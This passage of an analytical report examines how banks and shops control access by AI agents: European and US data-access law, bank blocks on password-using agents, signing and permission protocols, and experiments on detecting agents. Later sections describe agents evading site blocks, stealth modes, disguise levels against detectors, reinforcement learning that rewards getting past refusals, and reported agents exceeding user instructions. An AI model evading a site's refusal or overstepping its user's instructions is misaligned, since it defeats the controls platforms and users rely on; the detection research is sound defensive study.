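The remaining amount of password-based access is hard to estimate because each bank and aggregator sees only its own connections. It has clearly shrunk at the large firms. EMARKETER's *Schwab, Fidelity, JPMorgan continue the data access crackdown* reports that Charles Schwab followed Fidelity in restricting it, and that agreements over APIs have made shared passwords unnecessary "in many cases". Password-based access is most likely to survive at small banks that never built an API. But JPMorgan, the largest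 bank, was still detecting outsiders who had customers' passwords in October 2026, and some of these outsiders were by then AI agents.

### A right of access in Europe

The European Union regulated this access by law instead of leaving it to negotiation. Under its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since January 2018, a bank must let a licensed company read a customer's payment accounts, or start a payment from them, if the customer consents. The bank can't insist on a contract first, and in practice it can't charge for basic access.

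In return, the company must identify itself to the bank with a digital certificate, under technical standards that took effect in September 2019. The standards also limit it to fetching data four times a day when the customer isn't present, unless the bank agrees to more. A bank that offers an API must generally also let these companies use its ordinary online banking as a fallback, unless its regulator is satisfied that the API works well. A bank that wants to end screen scraping therefore has a reason to build a good API, although aggregators complained for years that many of the APIs were poor.

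PSD2 makes it safe for an aggregator to identify itself, because the bank can't refuse it access without a good reason, such as suspected fraud. The directive is less useful to the developer of an AI agent, who would need a licence or a licensed partner. It also covers only payment accounts, so it gives nobody a right to operate a customer's brokerage account or shop on the customer's behalf.

### The unfinished American rule

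Bank customers in the United States have a similar right on paper. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires banks to give customers their transaction data and other account information on request, subject to CFPB rules. The CFPB took until October 2024 to finish those rules. They required banks to supply the data in a standard format to customers and to companies acting for them, and barred banks from charging those companies. According to Orrick (2025), a law firm, the deadlines ran from April 2026 for the largest institutions to April 2030 for the smallest.

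Trade groups sued on the day the CFPB finalised the rule, and a federal court later stopped the agency from enforcing it, according to Bloom Credit, which sells credit-data services. Under new leadership, the CFPB reopened the main questions in August 2025. Its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) asked who may act as a customer's "representative" and who should bear the cost of requests. It also asked about security and privacy.

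The CFPB sent a new open banking proposal to the White House for review in August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). The text was not yet public. In June, a law firm reported that the agency was considering letting banks charge for data requests beyond a certain number of free ones, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Experts quoted in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) expect another lawsuit, from either the banks or the financial technology companies, depending on the fees.

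### JPMorgan sends a bill

In July 2025, without waiting for the new rule, JPMorgan told aggregators that it would start charging for customers' data. Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* reported that the fees would depend on what the data was for, and that aggregators might pass them on to the apps and eventually to consumers.

JPMorgan's complaint was partly about volume. Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025) quotes an internal memo saying that aggregators fetched data several times a day even when the customer wasn't using the app, and that this was "massively taxing our systems". Customers open a banking app about twice every three days, according to Bank of America's figures, so an aggregator that made all four daily visits allowed in Europe would connect six times as often as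 the customer. That is a fair reason to charge for heavy use or to limit it, but it doesn't establish whether JPMorgan's prices were close to its costs.

JPMorgan reached a deal with Plaid, one of the largest aggregators, in September 2025. CNBC reported that by November the bank had contracts to charge the companies behind more than 95% of aggregators' requests, after agreeing to lower prices than it first proposed.

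JPMorgan controls aggregators' access through paid agreements, which cover nearly all of the traffic. It could secure these agreements because the data sits behind a login and aggregators can't get the same data anywhere else. The timing also helped, because the 2024 rule would have made the data free, and aggregators had less bargaining power once that rule was in doubt.

### The banks block AI agents

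In autumn 2026 the banks faced password-sharing again, this time with AI agents. Dimon said on 13 October that JPMorgan would not let "just any outside agent" into customers' accounts because it was too risky for customers and the bank. According to a spokesperson in Hong's *'You don't want rogue agents'* (2026), JPMorgan refuses any agent it detects using a customer's banking password, but supports data sharing through open banking providers, meaning companies like Plaid. Dimon also seems to have repeated his point from 2016. According to a post on X relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026), he warned that responsibility for misuse could shift to customers who let an agent in.

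Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, confirmed a similar block two days after Dimon and called such logins unsafe for clients. At a conference later that month, he said Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week. Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, also notes that Citigroup and Bank of America have imposed similar limits.

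Fifty attempts a week is very few for a firm with tens of millions of accounts, and Wurster may be right to conclude that few clients want to give an agent their password. But Schwab can count only the agents it recognises. If a customer has already signed in, a local agent working in the same browser might never appear in Wurster's daily report.

Axios reported that some AI agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), though Reuters couldn't immediately verify this. If true, the report supports the banks' main worry. An agent that misreads an instruction can send money to the wrong person, which is worse than a budgeting app showing the wrong balance.

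The banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Schwab's shares fell more than 6% in one session on fears about Muse, and in September Schwab had introduced its own AI assistant, Charley. Still, security can't be just an excuse, because several financial firms give outside AI systems conditional access. The table draws on Cohen and Hong.

| Firm | What an outside AI system may do with official access |
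|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Receive data that customers share through open banking providers |
| Schwab | Read data in an Anthropic product for financial advisers; place trades for some clients; never move money |
| Scalable Capital (Germany) | Analyse portfolios and place trades that the customer approves; no payments or withdrawals |
| Robinhood | Trade shares and make card purchases without approval for each one |

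Schwab's approved connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking AI models to other software. Wurster argues that this connection lets Schwab control how the client signs in and what the AI model can do afterwards. Schwab controls neither when an agent logs in with a password. Muse also has an official way to get financial data, since users can link their accounts through Plaid and ask it about balances and investments. A financial firm may therefore let an agent read data through an approved connection but object to the same agent logging in with a user's password.

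The American right of access, even if the CFPB completes it, covers only information. It would help Muse tell a customer what is in an account, but it would not require Schwab to let Muse sell the customer's shares.

### Signing a request

Banks can negotiate with a handful of aggregators one at a time. An ordinary shop may receive agents from developers it has never heard of, so it first needs a reliable way to know which developer sent a visitor. Web Bot Auth, which engineers from Cloudflare, Google and other companies have been drafting as an internet standard, works as follows:

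1. The developer creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a standard address on its own website.
2. Before the agent sends a request to a shop, its software writes a short text containing the shop's domain, the location of the developer's key file, the time and an expiry time.
3. The software signs this text with the private key and attaches the signature to the request.
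4. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key. It rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks that the signature matches and hasn't expired.
5. The shop then applies whatever rule it has for that developer.

A valid signature shows that someone holding the developer's private key signed a request to this shop within the stated period. A thief who copied the signature couldn't use it at another shop, because the signed text names the shop it was meant for. The developer can also include a number that works only once, to stop the thief from reusing the signature at the same shop.

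The signature proves less about what the agent is doing. It doesn't have to cover the page requested or the contents of an order. It also doesn't show that the user agreed to anything or that the agent is still following the user's wishes, because an agent hijacked through planted text still produces valid signatures. Signing is also easier for agents that run in the cloud. A private key inside software on millions of laptops wouldn't stay private for long, so the developer of a local agent would have to sign requests on its own servers or give each copy a separate key.

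In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about the system's safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They thought identifiers were most worthwhile where an AI system could have a large effect, such as when it makes financial transactions.

Suppose that one Muse session out of 10,000 starts placing strange orders at a shop. If the signature identifies only Meta, the shop must find the session by other means or block all 10,000. With an identifier for each session, the shop could stop that session and report it to Meta, which could look up what went wrong. But if the identifier stayed the same from site to site, shops could use it to track a customer across the web. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that identifiers carry risks, and using a new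 identifier for each site and session would prevent most of this tracking.

### From a name to permission

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and announced in October 2025, applies signed requests to shopping. According to PPC Land, it is meant to help merchants tell legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots. A signed message identifies an agent that Visa trusts and can indicate whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. It can also carry payment details and help the shop recognise an existing customer.

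Visa could remove a misbehaving agent from its scheme, and every participating shop would then stop trusting it. A small shop could not impose that penalty alone. But an agent that uses the card already saved in a customer's Amazon account needs no special approval from Visa, so Visa could not use the scheme to stop it.

Neither system shows the shop what the customer has allowed. The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, is meant to do this. Meta and Sierra, which makes AI customer service software, announced it on 6 October 2026. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, lists Walmart, Shopify, Stripe, Genesys, Instinct and Rocket as the companies developing it with them. The list doesn't include Amazon or any of the banks in the table.

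Poppy, a protocol for personal agents, resembles a banking API. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent guide from poppy.md, explains the first draft. The agent fetches a file from the company's website that describes how to connect and what the company offers. It can ask about stock or returns as a guest. If the task requires an account, the customer signs in, typically on the company's own page, and chooses whether the agent may only read or also make changes.

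The company sets the outer limits on what an agent can do. The Personal Agent Protocol's website gives the example of a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations only after the user has signed in, and takes a booking only with the user's approval. This is an improvement on a shared password, which gives the agent everything or nothing. A shop that objects to agents placing orders could still let them compare prices.

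The protocol also lets Meta reach agreements with many retailers at once. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has moved furthest. PPC Land reports that in July 2025 Shopify was adding warnings to merchants' robots.txt files and requiring agents that buy things to have a human review the order. According to Sierra's announcement of version 1.0, every Shopify shop was to publish a Poppy file automatically by November 2026. Sierra also says that Muse looks for the file first on every site it visits, and that more than 100 companies have signed up as design partners.

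A post on a Korean forum for AI programmers, *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), describes a check of four live files on 17 November, three from Shopify shops and one from the financial company Mercury. All four still followed version 0.4, which version 1.0 can't read. That delay is ordinary for a six-week-old standard and should be easy to fix. The lack of signed approvals, and of payments tied to a particular approval, matters more. Both features were still on the list of future work, and a bank would probably want both before it let an agent move money.

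Shopify earns money from merchants' subscriptions and payments, so it still benefits when an agent makes the purchase. Amazon also sells advertising, which PPC Land puts at $56 billion a year, and agents don't look at ads. Shopify's welcome of agents is therefore weak evidence that Amazon will follow, though Amazon's chief executive told investors in October 2025 that the company was talking to possible partners with agents.

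### Why an agent would give its name

All of these schemes are voluntary for the agent, and a platform like Amazon can use the name an agent gives to refuse it. According to PPC Land, Perplexity also objects on principle, arguing that a user's agent should be indistinguishable from the user so that companies can't discriminate against it.

The choice can be written down with the quantities from the beginning of the report. A hidden agent succeeds with probability *p*, gains *V* from a success and pays *c* for an attempt. Let *L* be what its developer loses when the platform catches it, through a lawsuit or a ban, for instance. Let *a* be the chance that the platform admits an agent that identifies itself, *s* the extra value of official access, and *m* the fee. Giving its name is the better choice for the agent if

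*a*(*V* + *s* − *m*) > *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

If the platform refuses every agent, *a* is zero and so is the left side. A large enough penalty can deter the developer from sending agents at all, but no penalty can persuade it to send one that identifies itself, because the developer gains nothing by doing so. A platform that wants agents to identify themselves has to admit some of them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a purchase is worth 50 cents to the developer, a hidden agent succeeds 80% of the time, each attempt costs one cent and getting caught costs another 20 cents. Hiding then earns an average of 35 cents per attempt. If the shop always admits agents that identify themselves, it can charge up to 15 cents per purchase before hiding pays better. If it admits them only 60% of the time, hiding pays better even when official access is free, unless a purchase made through official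 access is worth over eight cents more to the developer than one made by a hidden agent.

A platform that blocks hidden agents more reliably can therefore charge more for access. If an update lets hidden agents through 95% of the time, a developer earns 45.5 cents by hiding, and the most the shop can charge falls from 15 cents to 4.5 cents. A developer may want a good way to evade blocks even if it intends to sign an agreement, because it can then get better terms.

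Better service is the easiest incentive to supply. An agent that clicks through web pages is slow and breaks when a page changes, as screen scrapers did, and an official connection avoids both problems. Muse looks for a Poppy file first, which suggests that Meta sees the benefit. However, *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean* (Manic, 2026) notes that Muse and OpenAI's agents, called dots, reach websites through either an official connector or a browser. An agent might use the connector for whatever the company running the website permits and the browser for the rest. To prevent that, the company must still be able to detect the agent's browser, or must offer enough through the connector that few customers need anything else.

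Liability could also discourage hiding, provided it falls on the developer, who decides whether an agent identifies itself. But Dimon's warning is aimed at customers, and US rules on electronic payments already tend to leave losses with them. If a customer gives someone else the means to use an account, the bank generally doesn't have to refund transfers that person makes before the customer tells the bank to stop them. How this applies to AI agents is unsettled. Leaving the loss with customers may discourage them from using agents at banks, but it gives developers only an indirect reason to change their software.

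A more useful rule would make developers responsible for what unidentified agents do, and limit their responsibility when an identified agent stays within the permissions the customer chose. Identifiers like those Chan and colleagues propose would help, because an investigator could trace a transaction to a particular session. Poppy doesn't yet settle who is responsible for a mistake, and Neely observes that a protocol can control access without assigning that responsibility.

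JPMorgan charges aggregators, and Cloudflare's pay per crawl charges crawlers, but a shop could instead pay developers a commission on orders from agents that identify themselves, as many shops already do for websites that send them customers. The fee *m* would then be negative. This might suit a retailer that wants more sales, but it would also give the developer a reason to favour shops that pay, and the customer might not know about the commission.

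A legal right of access would have the strongest effect on *a*, since the platform could no longer refuse an agent merely for being an agent. PSD2, for example, pairs such a right with a duty to identify oneself, and its licences give banks some assurance about whom they are admitting. But a licence takes time and money to get. A small developer might find it easier to stay hidden, or to go through a large company that already has a licence, as budgeting apps go through Plaid.

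In the United States, the first test may come from the CFPB's question about who counts as a consumer's representative. Dodd-Frank defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". Congress wrote that in 2010 with human agents and companies in mind. If the CFPB reads the phrase broadly, the developer of an AI agent might be able to demand a customer's data in its own name. If the CFPB requires a closer relationship, such as a legal duty to act in the customer's interest, most developers would have to take on that duty or keep relying on aggregators. Neither reading would help Comet or Muse gain access to Amazon, because section 1033 applies only to financial products and services.

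## Experiments on telling AI agents from people

Signed requests help a platform only with agents that sign them, and few agents do so yet. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, found no verified identity in 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate between July and September 2026. Unverified names can also be false. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, describes software that posed as AI agents in 414,210 visits to a marketplace while testing stolen passwords, and a real agent that posed as an ordinary desktop browser. A platform that wants to control agents therefore has to recognise those that give no name or a false one. Several research groups tested in 2026 how well platforms could do that.

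### The FP-Agent experiment

The most detailed test is FP-Agent, published in May 2026. Wang and colleagues built a website where a visitor could book a flight, shop or reply to a forum post. Each visitor got a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers always knew who was using it.

The researchers sent each of seven agents to the site 1,000 times, split across the three tasks. Five were commercial products: Comet, Claude for Chrome, Manus (owned by Meta), and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open-source. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, for a total of 546 sessions.

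From each session the researchers took 418 traits of the browser and computer, such as fonts and screen size, and 50 traits of behaviour, such as the time between key presses. They trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions to say whether a visitor was a person or one of the seven agents, and tested it on the rest. Their main score was F1, which combines precision *P* (how often a label is right when the classifier applies it) with recall *R* (the share of sessions deserving a label that get it):

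F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect classifier scores 1.

| What the classifier could use | F1 |
|---|---|
| Browser traits | 0.822 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.000 |

Browser traits did worse because they mostly describe the computer. On the researchers' Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome all produced the same fingerprint. The classifier attributed that fingerprint to Atlas because Atlas had produced it most often in the training data. Cloud agents were easier to pick out; ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported 13 processor cores and a single font.

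Even the score of 0.822 probably overstates how well browser traits distinguish agents from people. The students used their own computers and the local agents used the researchers', so no person shared a fingerprint with an agent. Comet's customers largely do share one. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that people and agents never overlap.

Behaviour depends more on the agent's own software. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent pasted their text. Claude for Chrome filled in fields without pressing any keys, unless its instructions told it to type. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, but on average only 1–10 milliseconds apart. The students typed far more slowly and unevenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the one before. The agents also scrolled in sudden jumps, and none moved the pointer continuously between clicks.

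Some habits identified a particular agent. Skyvern tended to type an answer, delete it and type an equivalent one. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac while using the Windows keyboard shortcut for pasting. An agent doesn't need any of these habits to shop, so a developer could probably remove many of them in an update.

### One agent in seven

Wang and colleagues then turned on Cloudflare's free tools against AI bots and sent the agents back to the site. The tools fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so the tools probably recognised it because it identified itself. The tools also stopped some requests from Anthropic's, Perplexity's and OpenAI's servers under declared names, but those companies' agents could do the tasks without those requests.

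The "one in seven" result is less damning for Cloudflare than it looks. FP-Agent was trained on about 800 sessions of each agent, all on the site where the researchers tested it. Cloudflare's tools had no such preparation, and the researchers didn't test its paid bot detection. The experiment does show that a filter that relies mainly on names gives a site little protection, because it stops the agent that identifies itself and admits the others.

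### From the laboratory to a shop

FP-Agent's near-perfect scores apply to tasks and agents that were in its training data. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Some of the mistakes may have been confusing one agent with another, which many shops wouldn't mind. Adding browser traits kept the score between 0.93 and 0.97, but those traits partly identified the researchers' own computers, so a shop couldn't expect them to help as much. The classifier also has no label for unfamiliar agents, so it must classify each one as a person or as one of the seven agents in its training data.

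A platform also needs time to observe behaviour. FP-Agent's score levelled off after about a minute when it used both kinds of trait, and after about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. Most of the agents had finished by then. Kang and colleagues identified every visitor correctly from complete sessions, but report an F1 of just over 60% after three requests. A shop can wait until the checkout to act, but a publisher that wants to keep an article from an agent has to decide before it sends the page.

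Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the students are a narrow sample. They came from one university, and a shop's customers are older and more varied. A customer with a password manager can fill in a login form without pressing keys, and one who navigates by keyboard may never move the mouse. Either could look more like an agent than any of the students did.

The agents were also an easy sample, because none seemed to be actively avoiding detection. Skyvern reported a different time zone and screen size from those of the computer it ran on, but this made it stand out from the other agents.

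### Detectors that know only people and bots

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, from July 2026, examined detectors trained without any data from agents. The researchers trained four detectors on 5,000 sessions, some of them recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs and the rest simulations of bots. They then tested the detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a common tool for controlling a browser with code. Each detector could answer only "human" or "bot".

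| Detector | Agents it classified as human |
|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees, each correcting the ones before) | 0% |
| Random forest (decision trees that vote) | 30.0% |
| SAINT (a transformer for tables of data) | 34.5% |
| MLP (a simple neural network) | 39.1% |

XGBoost's perfect score depended on features that the researchers describe as "coincidental", and they consider the detection brittle. The model had learned to treat gaps in the record, such as missing scrolling or no mouse movement before a click, as signs of a bot. It probably learned this from the simulated bots, many of which produced no mouse, scrolling or keyboard activity. Playwright happens to leave similar gaps, so XGBoost classified the agents as bots.

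To fix this, they added a third label, "agent", and trained on real agent sessions. Three types of classifier then caught every agent in the test data in each of ten random splits of the sessions.

However, these classifiers also relied largely on activity missing from the record. They had learned this pattern from real agents, whereas XGBoost had learned it from bots, but an agent that supplied the missing activity would weaken them all. The difference between a coincidental signal and a genuine one is therefore smaller than the paper suggests.

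The researchers also looked for the smallest set of measures needed to identify agents. They tried 9,401 combinations of up to five out of 17 measures of behaviour, added to some basic browser checks, and also removed measures one at a time from the full set. Two measures, the rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in click length, were enough to catch every agent without labelling any person or bot in the test data as an agent. Further measures mainly helped to separate people from bots.

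Using one measure alone, the classifier also caught every agent, but only because it labelled nearly every visitor an agent. About a third of those labels were right. A company could truthfully advertise that such a detector catches 100% of agents, so a detection rate is of little use without the false positive rate.

### Five levels of disguise

The same study tested whether an agent could escape the three-label classifiers by moving the mouse more like a person.

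| Level | How the agent behaved | Sessions | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No disguise | 1,025 | 100% |
| 2 | Followed simple rules for human-like movement and pauses | 150 | 100% |
| 3 | Used movements generated by a neural network trained on people | 300 | 100% |
| 4 | Added more human-like timing to those movements | 300 | 100% |
| 5 | Replayed recorded human movements | 524 | 100% |

Changing the pointer's path didn't help agents avoid detection because every version still operated the browser through Playwright, and the classifiers were recognising that automation tool rather than signs of an AI model. The researchers had expected an agent's pauses while its model processed to reveal it, but the classifiers still detected every agent when all measures of those pauses were removed.

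A perfect result at all five levels therefore applies only to evaders who keep using that kind of tool. The researchers acknowledge that an agent controlling the computer in a different way would probably escape detection, and some agents already work differently.

The people and the agents also did different tasks. The people solved CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms, read pages and logged in. The researchers still caught every agent after removing the measures most closely tied to the task, such as typing speed, which answers much of this objection. But the human recordings came from a public dataset and the agent recordings from the researchers' own experiment, so part of the difference could still come from the recording methods. All the agent sessions also used a single AI model.

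### AgentShield and the shortage of people

AgentShield has two detectors that score a visitor's whole form-filling session. One of its forms reveals new fields as the visitor completes earlier ones, which can show how long an agent takes to plan its next action. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), which compared AgentShield's published records with new tests, gives two sets of results for ordinary agents. The detectors flagged all 78 sessions by eight agent set-ups in one set and all 61 sessions by six set-ups in the other. AgentShield's comparison group has only 11 human sessions.

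*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) tested four classifiers on people, simple bots and AI agents doing the same shopping tasks. All four recognised all 24 human visits in the test. Their only mistakes were in telling bots from agents, and two of them labelled 47 and 46 bot visits as agents. Such mistakes matter to a shop that wants to admit shopping agents but block password-testing bots, though not to one that wants to keep out all software.

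Tests on so few people can't show that a detector is safe to use on customers. If a detector flags none of *n* independent human sessions as AI, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> at 95% confidence, or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Test | Human sessions | Highest plausible rate if none was wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentShield | 11 | 24% |
| *Proof-of-Agentness* | 24 | 12% |
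| Wang and colleagues | About 109 | 2.7% |

The last figure may be too favourable, because each student contributed several sessions and the classifier had probably trained on other sessions by the same students. In the earlier example, where 1% of visitors were agents, a shop could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of human visitors if 95% of its flags were to be correct. To show that a detector met that limit, researchers would need to test it on about 6,000 independent human sessions without it wrongly flagging any.

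### Getting in, passing as a person and coming back

An agent that "beats" a site's defences may only have reached a page. It might not pass as a person under closer inspection, or keep completing its task over many visits.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reports an experiment from early 2026 that tested six agents on sites with various defences, including CAPTCHAs, proof-of-work and Cloudflare's free tools. An agent succeeded if it submitted a form containing a code from the live page. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, got through every defence, and so did Claude for Chrome when it used the model Sonnet 4.5. With Opus 4.5, Claude for Chrome found the right place to click on one CAPTCHA but failed to click there.

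Yet the researchers could distinguish all six agents from people by combining traits of the network connection and the browser. The sites had let OpenClaw in even though its visits contained enough evidence to identify it. The human visits came from the same two laptops that ran the local agents, so different hardware can't explain the result. But two laptops don't represent the variety of computers that a real site's visitors use.

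Sometimes a visitor gets in because of where it connects from. One of Cloudflare's free tools let in even simple scrapers that openly identified themselves, apparently because their requests came from a university network with a good reputation. The tool might have blocked the same scrapers if they had connected from a data centre.

A site may also let simple automation reach its front page but block it on inner pages. In *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), websites denied an automated Chromium browser access to 6.0% of front pages, and the rate was about nine percentage points higher on inner pages. Browser Use was denied access to 5.3% of front pages and a similar share of inner pages. Each crawl covered more than 800 sites. These figures count pages denied, so they don't show whether Browser Use could have logged in or bought anything.

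Completing a task over many visits is harder to study, and none of these experiments followed an agent using one account for months. Wang and colleagues gave every trial a fresh copy of the site, so suspicious behaviour in one trial did not count against an agent in the next. A shop with customer accounts can keep a record across visits. Suppose its detector flags agents on only half of their visits and people on 1% of theirs, and the shop acts after two flags in ten visits. It would then catch 98.9% of the agents and wrongly accuse 0.4% of the people.

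That calculation assumes each visit is an independent test. A customer who uses voice control or has a tremor might look unusual every time, and would then accumulate flags as quickly as an agent. A person may also share an account's shopping with an agent, so even a correct flag doesn't show that the agent makes every purchase.

### Agents as sold and agents built to evade

In all of these controlled tests, a suitable detector with enough observation time could recognise agents in the form their developers sold or released in the first half of 2026. This includes agents that run on the user's own computer, which detectors often miss if they check only browser traits. The evidence is weaker on whether a shop could recognise agents without also flagging many customers.

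A developer's offer of a "stealth" mode is poor evidence that an agent can evade detection, because the mode can make the agent easier to catch. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* found that the ordinary cloud version of Browser Use passed both reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's free bot tools, while its stealth mode failed both. An address-checking service classed 98% of the stealth visits as coming from data centres, against 2% of the ordinary ones. The stealth mode of another agent, Crawl4AI, changed browser settings, which may have made them inconsistent.

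AgentShield's detectors flagged every session by ordinary agents. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, they did not flag an agent designed and tested to evade detectors, although the timing between its actions still differed from people's. A platform therefore can't assume that a detection rate measured on commercial products will hold for software built to evade detection.

This is compatible with the perfect results at five levels of disguise, because the agents in those tests all kept the automation tool that gave them away. Copying human mouse movements wasn't enough to hide them.

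Platforms can also study commercial agents more easily than private ones. Amazon can subscribe to Comet, run it a thousand times and train a detector on the results, much as Wang and colleagues did, and do so again after each update. Platforms can't do this with an agent that a ticket reseller has built for private use, and may have to learn about it from whatever visits they catch.

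## What changes when agents learn to evade

Most of the agents in those experiments did not try to hide, but that may change once sites start blocking them. A developer can rewrite an agent to evade blocks, the agent can find its own way round an obstacle during a task, or training can make it better at getting past blocks in general. All three could count as learning to evade, but they differ in who makes the decision, how fast the change spreads and how much evidence there is that it happens.

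### Patches, detours and trained habits

In the simplest case, engineers notice that a site has blocked their agent and release a patch that gets around the block, as Amazon says Perplexity did within 24 hours. People decide to do this, and every user gets the update. The platform can buy the new version, study it, and has until the next update to respond.

An agent can find a workaround without an engineer programming it. When a page returns an error, the model still has the user's request and a working browser, so it may look for the same information elsewhere or try another shop. Most workarounds are harmless, and people want them. For example, if a restaurant's booking page is down, a useful agent finds the phone number. A workaround becomes evasion when the site has refused the agent and the agent looks for a way past the refusal. The platform may then face a different attempt every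 time, but the agent has to start over in each session unless its software saves what worked.

An agent that gets past a block by chance during training can learn to do it regularly. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. Suppose the task is to buy a particular lamp, and the score is 1 if the order goes through and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that stops at a block and tells its user scores 0, the same as an agent that crashed. One that gets past the block and buys the lamp scores 1, so training rewards evasion even if nobody at the company wanted it.

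The developer can change the scoring, though a half-hearted penalty may not be enough. Let *g* be the chance that an attempt to get past a block succeeds, *k* the penalty for succeeding that way, *q* the chance that the grader notices, and *r* the score for stopping and reporting the block. Persisting scores better on average when

*g*(1 − *qk*) > *r*

Suppose *g* is 20%, the penalty cancels the whole score (*k* = 1), and the grader detects evasion half the time. Persisting then scores 0.1 on average, which beats stopping if stopping scores nothing. A score of 0.15 for an honest report would make stopping the better option. A larger penalty could also work, but it might teach the agent to get past blocks in ways the grader misses.

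There is good evidence for patches, but little evidence that agents evade blocks without a programmer's help. The most striking case is Mythos 5's long attempt to get past a sign-up CAPTCHA, but that happened during a test of its hacking skills, so persistence was part of the task. A shopping agent has no such instructions. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation searched its sites for activity by OpenAI's agents and found some. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was not very surprised, because wikis are a tempting target for "rogue agent swarms". But almost anyone can edit a wiki, so an agent can be active on one without getting past any block.

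Some evidence suggests that agents don't always try to evade blocks. ChatGPT stopped when Cloudflare showed it a block page in 2025. The models in *ScrapeBench* mostly fetched pages that the sites' rules forbade, but ignoring a rule is easier than defeating a barrier, and a model that ignores rules may not try to get past barriers.

The best evidence on training comes from CAPTCHA solvers that researchers deliberately trained. They show that a model can learn to evade when solving CAPTCHAs is the training task, but not that ordinary training on shopping or booking has taught models to evade by accident. An outsider would struggle to find out, because a trained habit and a patch can look identical from the website's side. Developers could answer this question in their system cards, the reports they publish on a model's testing, by stating how often the model was blocked and what it did next.

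### Filters that expect an opponent

Long before AI agents existed, spam researchers studied opponents that adapt. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter spam before sending it. Each alteration has a cost, so the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message past the filter, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth.

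One study tested a standard word-counting filter on 2,412 wanted messages and 481 spam messages. In one test the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and in another replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

| Filter and spam | Spam missed (of 481) | Wanted mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Standard filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects added words | 93 | 0 |
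| Standard filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Filter that expects synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words defeated the standard filter completely. The better filter checks whether a spammer could have produced an innocent-looking message by altering one that the standard filter would have caught. If so, it counts that as evidence of spam. It also blocked slightly fewer legitimate messages. Spammers who can alter a message rarely send the original, so the better filter treats mail that resembles unaltered spam as less suspicious.

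This applies directly to the detectors that caught Claude because its sessions lacked mouse and scrolling activity. Like the standard filter, they relied on something an evader could simply add. A detector built on Dalvi and colleagues' principle would give little credit for activity that is easy to fake.

But the result depends on assumptions that favor the filter. The filter was given the changes the spammer could make and how burdensome each one was, while the spammer believed it was still facing the old filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides adapt over many rounds, the contest never reached an equilibrium. The spammer added innocent words, the filter learned to associate those words with spam, and the spammer switched to others. Once the abandoned words looked innocent again, the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, both well above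 that of a filter that didn't account for the spammer's changes. A platform might similarly accept a contest that never settles if its defenses work well enough in the worst rounds.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector designed from the start to account for its opponent's response. A "Jury" publishes its rule, and a "Contestant" then changes its traits if it gains more from being accepted than it loses by changing. In the paper's example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

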